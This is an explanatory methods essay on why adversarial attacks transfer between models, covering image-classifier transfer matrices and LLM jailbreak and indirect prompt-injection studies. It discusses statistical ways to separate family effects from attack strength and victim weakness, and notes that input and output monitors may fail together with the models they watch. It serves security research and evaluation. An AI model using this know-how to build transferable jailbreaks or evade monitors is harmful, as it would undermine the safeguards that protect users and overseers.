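# Same-architecture bias in black-box attacks: shared weakness or shared model family

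## What does a transferred attack show?

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines an *adversarial example* as any input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model make a mistake, whether or not the mistake follows. In the classic case, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labels it a gibbon even though a person still sees a panda. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that the user of a language model uses to get around the restrictions on its answers. In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for someone else. These last two definitions follow the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025).

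An attacker with *white-box* access knows the whole system, including its weights, and can calculate which change to an input would do the most damage. An attacker with *black-box* access knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Many "grey-box" cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently, and the meanings differ considerably. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, separates attackers who can query a model repeatedly and adjust from those who get no feedback before they attack.

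An attacker who cannot see inside the *victim model* can develop an attack on a different model, the *source model*, and hope that it also works on the victim. Much of the literature calls the source model a surrogate or substitute. It may be a downloadable open-weight model, a model the attacker trains from scratch, or a copy the attacker trains to imitate the victim's answers. An attack that succeeds on both the source and the victim has *transferred*. Reusing the attack without changes is *unchanged transfer*, or zero-shot transfer. If a tester instead adapts the attack to the victim, or trains a new one of the same kind, the result is a *re-optimised attack*. Its success shows that the victim is vulnerable to that kind of attack, but not that the original attack transfers.

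The usual measure is the *transfer success rate*, the share of attacks from a source model that also succeed on a given victim. The rates for several sources and victims form a *transfer matrix*, with sources as rows and victims as columns. Papers differ on what counts as success. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts every adversarial image x′ with true label y that the victim f mislabels, so that f(x′) ≠ y. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) formally defines transfer by the inputs x for which the distortion changes the victim's answer, so that f(x) ≠ f(x′). Before any distortion is added, a victim that mislabels a fifth of ordinary images already scores about 20% on the first count, unless the tester has removed those images, and zero on the second.

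### Three explanations for one number

Suppose an attacker develops ten attacks on her own model and tries them on another model, where six succeed. Models in general may be vulnerable to such attacks, or these two models may belong to the same family. The second model may also be so fragile that six in ten attacks would succeed whichever model they were developed on. Each explanation could account for the 60% success rate, so she can't distinguish between them by repeating the same ten attacks.

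The same explanations apply to models. A *common weakness* is a flaw that many models have, whatever their origin. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early account of such a weakness in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that models behave largely linearly, so small changes to many pixels add up, across architectures and training sets. A *family trait* is a flaw that the victim has because it is related to the source. A *soft victim* is a model that almost any attack would break, so we learn little about the attack or the source from its failure.

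Researchers who try to explain transfer usually find that more than one of these contributes. Suya and colleagues attribute success both to the similarity of source and victim and to how well the attack generalises beyond the source. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) points to the alignment of the two models' gradients (whether the same small change to an input hurts both) and to the size of the victim's own gradients (how strongly it reacts to small changes of any origin). Alignment is a similarity between the models, while large gradients are a weakness in the victim itself.

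*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of transfer that fits all three explanations. An automated system generated a jailbreak for Llama-3-70B, and the jailbreak also drew an unsafe response from OPT-125m, a far smaller model. The paper treats this as transfer despite differences in architecture and size, which suggests a common weakness. But both models are transformers from Meta. OPT-125m is also a plain next-word predictor from 2022 with no safety training, which is probably enough by itself to explain the unsafe response.

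### The first transfer experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" and discovered transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They trained small networks to read handwritten digits, distorted images until a given network misread every one, and then tested the other networks on those images.

Some of the resulting transfer rates may reflect the strength of the attack or an error-prone target rather than a shared model family. Images made on one simple linear classifier fooled another 87.1% of the time, and the two differed only in how heavily training had penalised large weights. In the opposite direction the rate was 11.7%, close to the 10% of undistorted training images that this target got wrong anyway. The two classifiers are equally similar in both directions, so similarity cannot explain the gap. The likelier cause is attack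 strength, since the images that transferred well carried distortions more than 1.5 times as large. The same table includes a very heavily penalised classifier that misread between 21% and 25% of the images from four of the five other networks, but it also misread about 21% of the undistorted images, so these rates are little evidence of transfer.

A second experiment tested whether transfer needs shared training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, on the other half. They then enlarged all distortions to a common size. Images made on the first network fooled the second, which shared its data, 98% of the time and the third, which shared its layer sizes, 43% of the time. Random noise of equal size caused errors below 3%, so the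 size of the distortions alone cannot explain the transfer between networks with no training image in common. Oddly, images made on the third network fooled the first 27% of the time but the second, with which it shared neither data nor layer sizes, 50% of the time. Three networks are too few to settle much, and all three were small, fully connected and trained on the same kind of digit, so by later standards even the pair with different data and layer sizes was very similar.

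Papernot and colleagues compared different types of learning algorithm: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They called transfer between two models of the same type *intra-technique* and transfer between types *cross-technique*. To test intra-technique transfer, they trained five models of each type on separate portions of the digit data. Attacks transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94% and between neural networks at rates of at least 49%, but less readily within the other types. Cross-technique results depended heavily on the victim. The decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the samples, depending on the source, and the neural network between 0.82% and 38.27%. Attack strength also varied, since the distortions made on the decision tree were about a tenth the size of the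 others.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They used 800 queries to train a logistic regression model to copy each service's answers, and attacks made on the copies caused misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. They concluded that machine learning methods are in general vulnerable to such attacks "regardless of their structure". The attacks clearly endangered both services, but the general conclusion is less well supported, because training a model to reproduce the victim's answers makes it resemble the victim. Goodfellow later gave a similar explanation, in which attackers who train on their own data rely partly on luck, while those who train a copy get higher transfer rates as it learns the victim's decision boundary.

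### Which model is the attacker?

In work on image classifiers, attacks are usually computed on the source model. In work on language models, another language model often writes them. "Attacker model" can now mean either the source model or the model that writes the attack. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (Idika and Akturk, 2021) uses it for the source model, on which the adversarial images are generated. NIST uses it for the model that writes jailbreaks in automated testing, alongside a target and a judge. *Attack-writing model* is a clearer name for that second role. The attack-writing model need not be the source. One model can write prompts, a second can be the practice target on which they first succeed, and a third can be the victim.

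The *judge* is the model or rule that decides whether an attack has succeeded. For image classifiers, comparing two labels is enough. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) explain in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that the choice of judge matters a great deal for language models. Some testers search the answer for stock refusal phrases, but this would count a useless or irrelevant reply as a success if it contained none of them. Others use another language model to score how harmful and helpful the answer is. Angell and colleagues collect ten answers to each prompt and record both the average and the maximum score, because a prompt that works only once in ten tries is weak by its average but can be a success by its maximum.

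Each of these models can be related to the victim or to another model in the test. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the victims are a Qwen and a Llama model, a Mistral model writes the attacks, and the judge is a classifier built on Mistral. The study has no separate source model, since the writer works on the victim directly. The writer and judge are related to each other, but neither comes from the same developer as a victim. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tests attack-writing models from several developers, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, against Argon itself. Argon showed advantages over weaker writers, which the study attributes to general skill. That may well be true, but Argon would do well whether the cause was its skill or its match with the victim. *Self-bias* is the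 part of a measured success rate that exists only because the attacker and victim are the same model or close relatives.

An automatic judge's errors can bias the comparison even when the judge is unrelated to the models being tested. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small language models with planned degrees of kinship and compared which jailbreaks worked on each. Close relatives give nearly identical answers, so a judge that misreads one model's answer will also misread the other's, and the two models will seem to agree more than they do. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,200 answers by hand. Close relatives still agreed more than distant ones, by 0.156 on a correlation scale, compared with 0.203 when the automatic judge did the labelling.

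### What counts as a family

Two models can belong to the same "family" in several ways. They may share an *architecture*, the plan of their layers and connections. They may have *inherited weights* from a common source, as when two companies fine-tune the same pretrained model. They may have learned from the same *training data*, or one may have learned from the other's outputs, which is called *distillation*. They may also come from the same *developer*, in which case they often share much of the above, as well as a safety training method.

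For language models, architecture is the least useful of these labels. Angell and colleagues study 20 models from what they call three families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but describe leading language models in general as "decoder-only transformers". Under Papernot's scheme, every transfer among the 20 would be intra-technique. A claim that a jailbreak works "across architectures" may therefore mean only that it works across developers, and a "same-architecture" effect among chatbots may come from shared weights or data. All 150 models that Chang and colleagues study have the same architecture, but the agreement between two models on which jailbreaks work averages 0.984 if they share pretrained weights, 0.811 if they share only the pretraining data, and 0.779 if they share neither.

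A model's developer is an unreliable label too. Angell and colleagues trained a Qwen model (the student) on a Llama model's (the teacher's) answers to harmless instructions, and did the same with two other pairs from different developers. Attacks made on the students then transferred better to their teachers, although the students were trained on none of the teachers' answers to harmful requests. Partly for this reason, Angell and colleagues measure *representation similarity* rather than rely on names. Representation similarity is the degree to which inputs that are close together in one model's internal activations are also close together in the other's.

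Whether a weakness counts as a family trait or a common one also depends on how "family" is defined. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that Ilyas and colleagues proposed that vulnerability is a property of the data set rather than of any training method, which would explain why attacks transfer between architectures. If so, all models trained on that data share the weakness and form a family defined by their data. A finding of *same-family advantage*, the extra success on related victims that remains after allowing for attack strength and victim weakness, therefore means little until the tester specifies how the models are related.

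### What depends on the answer

The reason an attack transfers affects whether a claimed threat to unseen models is real. NIST notes that transfer makes open-weight models a practical starting point for attacks on closed systems. If the cause is a common weakness, every developer of a closed model should assume exposure. If it is a family trait, the warning applies mainly to products related to the source model, and closed developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to identify them. Success against a poorly defended model is no evidence about better-defended ones.

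The distinction also affects whether using a variety of models protects anyone. NIST observes that a small number of foundation models support a wide range of applications, so a family trait in one of them could expose many products at once. A company could reduce that risk by adding a second model from an unrelated family, but this would add little protection against a weakness common to both. Monitoring has a similar problem: NIST warns that models which screen inputs and outputs may fail together with the models they watch. Papernot and colleagues tested variety directly by letting their five types of classifier vote. Samples made on the logistic regression model still fooled the vote 44.14% of the time, but this is limited evidence against variety because that model was one of the five voters. Transfer can also be useful to defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with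 Draft Models* examines whether small models could provide early warning for large ones, which would work only for attacks that break both.

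## How can a family effect be separated from a strong attack or a weak victim?

A transfer matrix can often separate a family effect from a strong attack or a weak victim, which a single success rate can't do. Every entry in a row has the same source, so differences between them come from how weak each victim is or how closely it is related to the source. Differences within a column, where the victim stays the same, come from how strong each source is or how closely it is related to the victim.

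The diagonal, where source and victim are the same model, should stay out of both comparisons. The attacker has usually optimised the attack on that very model, so a high success rate there shows only that the optimisation worked. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) attacked the image classifier ResNet-50 and fooled it with every image. The same images fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 49% of the time, and a large vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, 1% of the time. Counting the 100% as a same-family result would greatly exaggerate the family effect.

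Diagonal cells, which test an attack on the model it first broke, distort the results most when the victim is robust. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected prompt injections in a public competition and reran 2,679 successful ones on every competing model, including the one each had first broken. Only 2.5% of them, or about 67, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. But 44 of the 2,679 had first broken Opus, and at least half of those worked again, so about a third of the apparent transfer to Opus came from attacks that had already broken it.

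### The additive model

The simplest way to separate the three explanations is to treat success as a sum:

success = source strength + victim weakness + same-family advantage

The last term applies only where source and victim are related. Hoff (2018), in *Additive and multiplicative effects network models*, reviews the general form of this model, which statisticians use for data on pairs, such as trade between countries:

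yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + βxᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

In a transfer matrix, yᵢⱼ is the success of attacks from source i on victim j, μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the source's strength, and bⱼ is the victim's weakness. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the source and victim belong to the same family and 0 otherwise, so its coefficient β is the same-family advantage. The error term εᵢⱼ includes chance and everything else the statistical model omits.

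Take an invented example with two families, A and B, each with one source and one victim:

| | Victim A2 | Victim B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source A1 | 60% | 30% |
| Source B1 | 50% | 40% |

Attacks from A1 do 30 points better on their relative A2 than on B2, and a tester with only this row might report a 30-point family effect. But attacks from B1 also do better on A2, by 10 points, although B1 and A2 are unrelated. A2 is simply the softer victim. The columns give a fairer comparison. On A2 the related source beats the unrelated one by 60 − 50 = 10 points, and on B2 by 40 − 30 = 10 points. The same-family advantage is the average:

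((60 − 50) + (40 − 30)) / 2 = 10 points

The remaining 20 points of the raw gap are the difference in weakness between A2 and B2.

Both columns are needed because sources can differ in strength. Suppose A1's attacks were 10 points stronger on every victim, with rates of 70% and 40%. The column gaps would then be 20 and 0 points, but their average would still be 10, because the extra strength raises the related cell in one column and the unrelated cell in the other.

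*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a row comparison can mislead. In this study, language models from four families acted as judges, choosing between answers written by models from the same four families. Along the rows, Qwen judges seemed to favour Qwen answers by 16 points, and Yi judges seemed to have no preference for Yi answers. These figures mostly followed the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared how related and unrelated judges treated the same family's answers, the advantage was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and positive for all four families. One column was enough for each family because every judge had a fixed total of support to give out, so none could be more generous overall, whereas some attack sources can be stronger overall than others.

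For larger matrices, testers can use regression to estimate all the terms together. Subtracting row and column averages works poorly when the diagonal is missing, because each row's average leaves out a different victim.

Victim weakness can account for almost all the variation in attack success. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, optimised jailbreaks against each of seven safeguards around a language model, and against the model without any, then tried every set on every safeguard. The safeguard being tested explained 97.7% of the variation in success, and the search that produced the prompts explained 0.7%. Most success rates were high even when prompts were tested on safeguards they hadn't been optimised against. This is weak evidence that the attacks transfer well, because four of the seven safeguards hardly ever changed the model's answers, so there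 was little for an attack to adapt to. They recommend always including the undefended model as a control, which would reveal when safeguards have so little effect.

The additive model can also miss pair-specific effects unrelated to family, such as the effect of a capability gap between the attack-writing model and the victim. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 600 such pairs and reports that success drops sharply once the victim is more capable than the writer. Separate terms for the writer and the victim don't fully capture this drop. If the related models in a test are closer in capability than the unrelated ones, the drop may look like a family effect, so the capability gap should have its own term.

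### Rates near 0 or 100%

Percentage points work poorly when success rates are near 0% or 100%. A two-point rise is minor from 50% to 52%, but from 2% to 4% it doubles the victim's failures. The additive model can also predict impossible rates. If an average source breaks a robust victim 3% of the time, the model predicts −7% for a source that is 10 points weaker.

Researchers therefore often work with the *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and take the natural logarithm so that effects still add up. The four rates in the example, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, become log-odds of about 0.41, 0, −0.41 and −0.85. The same-family advantage is then

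((0.41 − 0) + (−0.41 + 0.85)) / 2 ≈ 0.42

This corresponds to an *odds ratio* of about 1.5, meaning that a shared model family multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.5. The same ratio would raise the success rate against a victim from 50% to 60%, but from 2% to only about 3%. For comparison, Awuni and colleagues find an odds ratio of 1.31 between related and unrelated judges.

A success rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, and real matrices contain such rates. In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B had a 0% success rate on Opus. Fitting a logistic regression to the individual attacks, instead of converting each cell's rate to log-odds, usually solves this.

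### Counting only attacks that worked on the source

Many studies leave out attacks that failed on the source. Yu and colleagues take the images that fool the source and report the share that also fool the victim. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* defines its transfer matrix for jailbreaks in the same way. That share matters to an attacker who already has a working attack. But it covers only attacks strong enough to fool the source, and a more robust source makes that selection stricter.

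Suppose that no two models are related, that 20 of 100 attacks break every model, and that each of the other 80 has an independent 25% chance of breaking any given model. A victim will fail on about 40 of the 100. If the tester keeps only the 40 or so that worked on the source, the victim fails on 25 of them, or 62.5%. If the source is more robust, so that each of the other 80 has only a 5% chance of breaking it, about 24 attacks remain and the same victim fails on 21 of them, or 87.5%. The measured transfer rate has risen by 25 points with no change in the attacks or the victim.

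This probably explains part of what Dziemian and colleagues found. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% in the competition, and from 2.5% to 53% when successful attacks were rerun. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. That may be right, but selection alone could produce the same pattern.

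It is safer to include failed prompts in the analysis. Angell and colleagues use all 10,329 of their adversarial prompts and measure how well a prompt's average score on the source model separates the prompts that succeed on the victim from those that fail. But some harmful requests are easier to get answered on any model, which makes any two models look alike. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this problem by running the same search three times against the same undefended model. Success on individual requests had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Among pairs without the strongest safeguard, the average correlation was 0.585, and it fell to 0.171 after they allowed for the difficulty of each request.

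A tester can account for this by adding a difficulty term for each request. The Rasch model from educational testing similarly uses one number for each test-taker and one for each question. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) applies it to jailbreak results from 79 models.

### Failures without an attack

Some victim models give harmful answers even without an attack. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports that on plain harmful requests from one benchmark, Koala-7B gave harmful answers 32% of the time and Llama-2-7B-Chat never did. The paper therefore subtracts the success rate without the attack from the success rate with it. If an attack succeeded 40% of the time on both models, it would have added 8 percentage points on Koala and 40 on Llama.

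The no-attack rate also depends on the requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests on which an earlier study reported a 31% no-attack rate for the same Llama model. Many of the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the ten requests about political activities to be a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test.

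In the invented example, subtracting a no-attack rate of 20% from both of A2's results would leave the same-family advantage at 10 points, because both results would fall by the same amount. It would, however, lower the estimate of how much the attacks transfer overall. A cleaner solution is to drop every request that any victim answers without an attack, so that all victims face the same list. Yu and colleagues did something similar, keeping only images that all seven of their sources classified correctly. But they tested 18 victims, so some errors by the other 11 may have had nothing to do with the attack.

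### Too few families and a test by shuffling

Angell and colleagues plot 380 pairs of models, but the pairs come from only 20 models in three families. Both quantities in the plot are the same in either direction, so there are at most 190 distinct points. Each model contributes to 19 of them, so one unusual model can shift many points.

Treating such pairs as independent makes chance patterns look significant. Hart, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis*, simulated networks of 20 animals with two unrelated measures for each pair, both of which depended partly on the individual animals. At the usual 5% threshold, ordinary regression gave a false alarm 37% of the time instead of 5%. In Hoff's example of trade among 30 countries, exports seemed to rise with citizens' access to government in the exporting country, and the estimate was 4.2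 times its standard error. After he allowed for many pairs sharing a country, the estimate was the same but only 0.9 times its standard error.

Shuffling the family labels gives a better test. The tester calculates the same-family advantage with the true labels, then reassigns the labels to the models at random, keeping the size of each family, and calculates the advantage again. Each model keeps its whole row and column of results, so the shuffle doesn't change how strong it is as a source or how weak it is as a victim. *Segregation within school classes* describes an equivalent step for pupils, in which the same random reordering is applied to both the rows and the columns. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an advantage at least as large as the real one.

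With few models, the test can't produce a low p-value. In the invented example, the sources can be matched with the victims in only two ways, which give advantages of +10 and −10 points, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/2. Six models in three families of two can be grouped in 15 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/15, or about 7%. Eight models in four families of two can be grouped in 105 ways, which lowers the minimum to 1/105, or about 1%. Adding attacks doesn't help, because even thousands of attacks on four models only make the same four rates more precise.

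The choice of what to shuffle also matters. Awuni and colleagues report p = 0.0002 from a test that shuffles at the prompt level. This is strong evidence that their four families would show the effect on new prompts, but little evidence that a fifth family would. If a tester also wants to control for something like model size, *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* recommends shuffling the residuals from a regression rather than the original data.

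Shuffling doesn't correct for hidden groups. In simulations by Hart and colleagues, its false alarm rate was 6.4% when each pair depended only on its two members, but 19.5% when groups of four influenced both measures. Models from different developers could form such a group if they learned from the same teacher.

### Judges and repeated attempts

Suppose that a victim truly fails on a share α of attacks. If the judge recognises a share h of the real successes and wrongly counts a share e of the failures, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected measured rate is

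hα + e(1 − α)

In one example, two victims each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each victim.

A lenient judge has a high e, meaning that it often counts failed attacks as successes. With h = 90% and e = 30%, it would report 30% transfer even if no attack had worked. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges considerably overestimated transfer in this way. In the invented example, this judge would raise the measured average success rate from 45% to 57% but shrink the same-family advantage from 10 points to 6, because it misclassifies some successes and some failures. It could create a false advantage only if its errors depended on the combination of source and victim, for instance if attacks from one family made victims in that family ramble in a way that the judge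 wrongly scored as compliance. A judge related to the model that wrote the attacks could also be biased.

Judges can also be too strict. The automatic grader that Alotaibi and Ahmed used returned no verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader counted 167 of those as successes. Still, the ranking of victims may depend less on the judge than the success rates do. Helm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the success rates from a simple search for refusal phrases and those from a language-model judge.

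Repeated attempts raise success rates quickly. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% after 392 attempts. One study allowed its own method that many attempts per request but allowed a rival method only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each at a setting that makes answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The no-attack baseline therefore needs as many attempts as the attack.

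Repeated attempts also change the apparent family effect. Suppose that every attack in the invented example gets five independent attempts and that all attacks in a cell are equally strong. The four success rates rise to between 83% and 99%. The same-family advantage falls from 10 points to about 5.6, but rises from 0.42 to about 1.0 in log-odds. A best-of-five result isn't comparable with a single attempt on either scale, so attacks in every cell should get the same number of attempts.

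The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Many successful attacks later failed when rerun on the same model, so a failure on a new victim may reflect an unreliable attack rather than a difference between the models. The success rate of reruns on the source model is a useful baseline.

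### Similarity measured by transfer

Researchers who want to explain transfer by the similarity of two models need a measure of similarity that isn't based on transfer. Hwang and colleagues, for example, score how similar image classifiers are by how well attacks transfer between them. This score can show which models group together, but using it to explain why attacks transfer within a group would be circular.

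Angell and colleagues largely avoid this by measuring representation similarity on 10,000 harmless prompts. However, they read each model's activations about 80% of the way through its layers because that depth predicted transfer best, so some of the reported relationship may come from picking the most favourable depth. Choosing the depth on one set of models and testing it on another would rule this out.

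A measure of the victim's weakness can itself include the family effect. If three of the four sources in a test belong to family A, the family advantage raises three of the four success rates that are averaged for A2. A tester who uses that average to measure A2's weakness will subtract part of the family effect. Awuni and colleagues had a similar problem because they estimated answer quality from the same judges whose bias they were studying. They recalculated quality without same-family pairs, and separately used the verdicts of human readers who didn't know which model had written which answer. The family effect barely changed in either case.

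## How much better do attacks transfer between image classifiers of the same family?

Researchers can test the same-family advantage directly with image classifiers, because they can download dozens of models with known architectures and try attacks between every pair. Most of these models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. "Family" in this research therefore usually means a shared architecture, and even models from different families tend to share training data.

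### Two early transfer matrices

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested two networks from each of three convolutional architectures, which scan an image with small filters. VGG is a plain stack of layers, ResNet adds shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and DenseNet connects each layer in a block to all the later ones. The test used 5,000 images that every network classified correctly. No pixel could change by more than 15 units on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One attack made the whole change in a single step, and the other took five smaller steps and recalculated the best direction each time. These are the average success rates of the five-step attack, without the diagonal:

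| Source | ResNet victims | VGG victims | DenseNet victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 50% | 48% | 44% |
| VGG | 19% | 91% | 14% |
| DenseNet | 56% | 57% | 76% |

Attacks between the two VGG networks succeeded 91% of the time, while attacks from the other architectures fooled them 40% to 59% of the time. ResNet showed hardly any family effect, and attacks from DenseNet fooled the ResNets more often than attacks from the other ResNet did.

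Each network appears equally often as a source and as a victim, both among the related pairs and among the unrelated ones. Differences in attack strength and victim weakness therefore cancel out, and the same-family advantage is simply the difference between two averages:

72.4 − 39.7 ≈ 33 points

The true grouping gives a larger advantage than any of the other 14 ways of pairing the six networks, so the shuffling test's p-value is 1/15, the lowest possible.

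The size of a family effect depends on the attack as well as on the models. With the single-step attack, the same-family advantage on the same networks is only 14 points (48.0 − 33.9). An attack that takes several steps can adapt more closely to its source model, which helps against models of the same family and can hurt against others. Moving from one step to five raised the success rate between the VGG networks from about 60% to 91%, but lowered the rate for attacks made on VGG-13 and tested on DenseNet-121 from 19.1% to 15.9%.

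Wu and colleagues also stressed that transfer is asymmetric. The five-step attack succeeded 58.7% of the time from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 but only 15.9% of the time in the other direction. (Their text gives 19.1%, which is the single-step figure.) They concluded correctly that similarity can't fully explain transfer, because it has no direction, but the asymmetry isn't evidence against a family effect. Attacks from the VGG networks did badly on all unrelated victims, with an average success rate of 17%, while attacks from the DenseNets averaged 57%. The VGG networks were also easier to fool. DenseNet-121 being both a stronger source and a harder victim than VGG-13 is enough to produce the gap.

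A source model's size may partly explain how well its attacks transfer. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues found that images made on a network with no hidden layers fooled deeper networks about 63% of the time, while those made on a network with eight hidden layers fooled shallower ones only about 30% of the time. If a tester's related sources are smaller than the unrelated ones, the difference in size could look like a family effect.

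In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test on all 306 source-victim combinations of 18 ImageNet models from seven architecture families. With a multi-step attack, the transfer rate between models of different depths within the DenseNet, ResNet or VGG family was close to 100%, while transfer to other architectures was often much lower. They concluded that most attacks transfer only within a family, and suggested that an outsider could identify a hidden model's architecture by trying attacks from several families and seeing which worked.

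VGG was the exception. Its attacks transferred well to all 17 other models, whereas in the earlier test it was the weakest source. Larger distortions may partly explain the difference, since Su and colleagues let pixels change by up to 30% of their range, about five times the earlier limit. But VGG attacks also transferred well at a limit of 10%, so distortion size is probably not the whole explanation. The two studies also used different versions of VGG. Those in the earlier test included batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers and was not part of the original design. A tester therefore can't judge from the name "VGG" alone whether a source is strong or weak. An outsider trying to identify a hidden model would also learn little from the success of an attack that works on every model.

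Image size is a possible confounder in this test. The 18 models take inputs of different sizes, and Su and colleagues found that resizing an adversarial image can greatly weaken it. They therefore cropped images that were too large for the victim model and added a white border to those that were too small. Both steps change the image in ways unrelated to the attack. If related models share an input size more often than unrelated ones, some of the apparent family effect comes from this processing.

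### A similarity score for 69 classifiers

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers. They chose models with accuracies between 79% and 83%, so that large differences in quality would not dominate the results, and left out models with unusual training, such as extra data or distillation. Their score for two models A and B is

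SAT(A, B) = log max{ εₛ, 100 × (1 / 2|X|) Σ [ 𝟙(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 𝟙(B(x_A) ≠ y) ] }

The sum runs over X, the set of images that both models classify correctly. The true label of an image is y, and x_A and x_B are the versions of the image made to fool A and B. Each 𝟙 equals 1 if the model misclassifies the image made to fool the other model, and 0 otherwise. The small constant εₛ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The score is the logarithm of the average transfer success rate in the two directions, in per cent. If A's images fool B 20% of the time and B's images fool A 10% of the time, the average is 15% and the score is about 2.7, using natural logarithms. The maximum score is log 100, or about 4.6.

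The average score across all pairs was 2.73, which corresponds to a success rate of about 15%. For comparison, Hwang and colleagues retrained two architectures, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer called ViT-S, several times. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.

| What differed between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
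| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The percentages are the average scores converted back into success rates. They are typical values rather than exact averages, because averaging logarithms gives less weight to high rates.

Attacks therefore transfer much better between two copies of one architecture trained with the same method than between an average pair of models from the collection. But much of that advantage disappears when the training method changes, for example to use different image augmentation or self-supervised learning. On the logarithmic scale, changing the method closes half to two-thirds of the gap between retrained copies and an average pair. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture contributes more to diversity than training does. However,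 this comparison is probably biased towards architecture, because the 69 models also differ in parts of their training, which lowers the average of 2.73 too.

To find out which parts of an architecture matter, they described each model by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict two models' similarity from the components in which they differed. They scrambled one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The base architecture (convolutional network, transformer or MLP-Mixer) mattered most. The design of the input layer and the size of the input image mattered about as much as basic components such as the activation function or the presence of attention layers. Depthwise convolution, a form of convolution that takes less computation, made little difference.

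The result for image size may partly reflect resizing. When two models took inputs of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resized the adversarial image, which had weakened attacks in the earlier study of 18 models. Two models with different input sizes would then score as dissimilar even if they had the same weakness.

They also sorted the models into ten clusters by their scores. Some clusters didn't match the models' architecture names, so a tester who relied on names would have labelled some pairs wrongly. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, but it fell into a cluster with Swin-T and several other transformers. Models in that cluster typically divide the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels at the input layer. Two vision transformers of the same basic design, ViT-S with 16 × 16 patches and ViT-B with 32 × 32 patches, landed in different clusters, and ViT-B was grouped mainly with convolutional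 networks. Two versions of ResMLP, which uses neither convolution nor attention in its main layers, were also separated.

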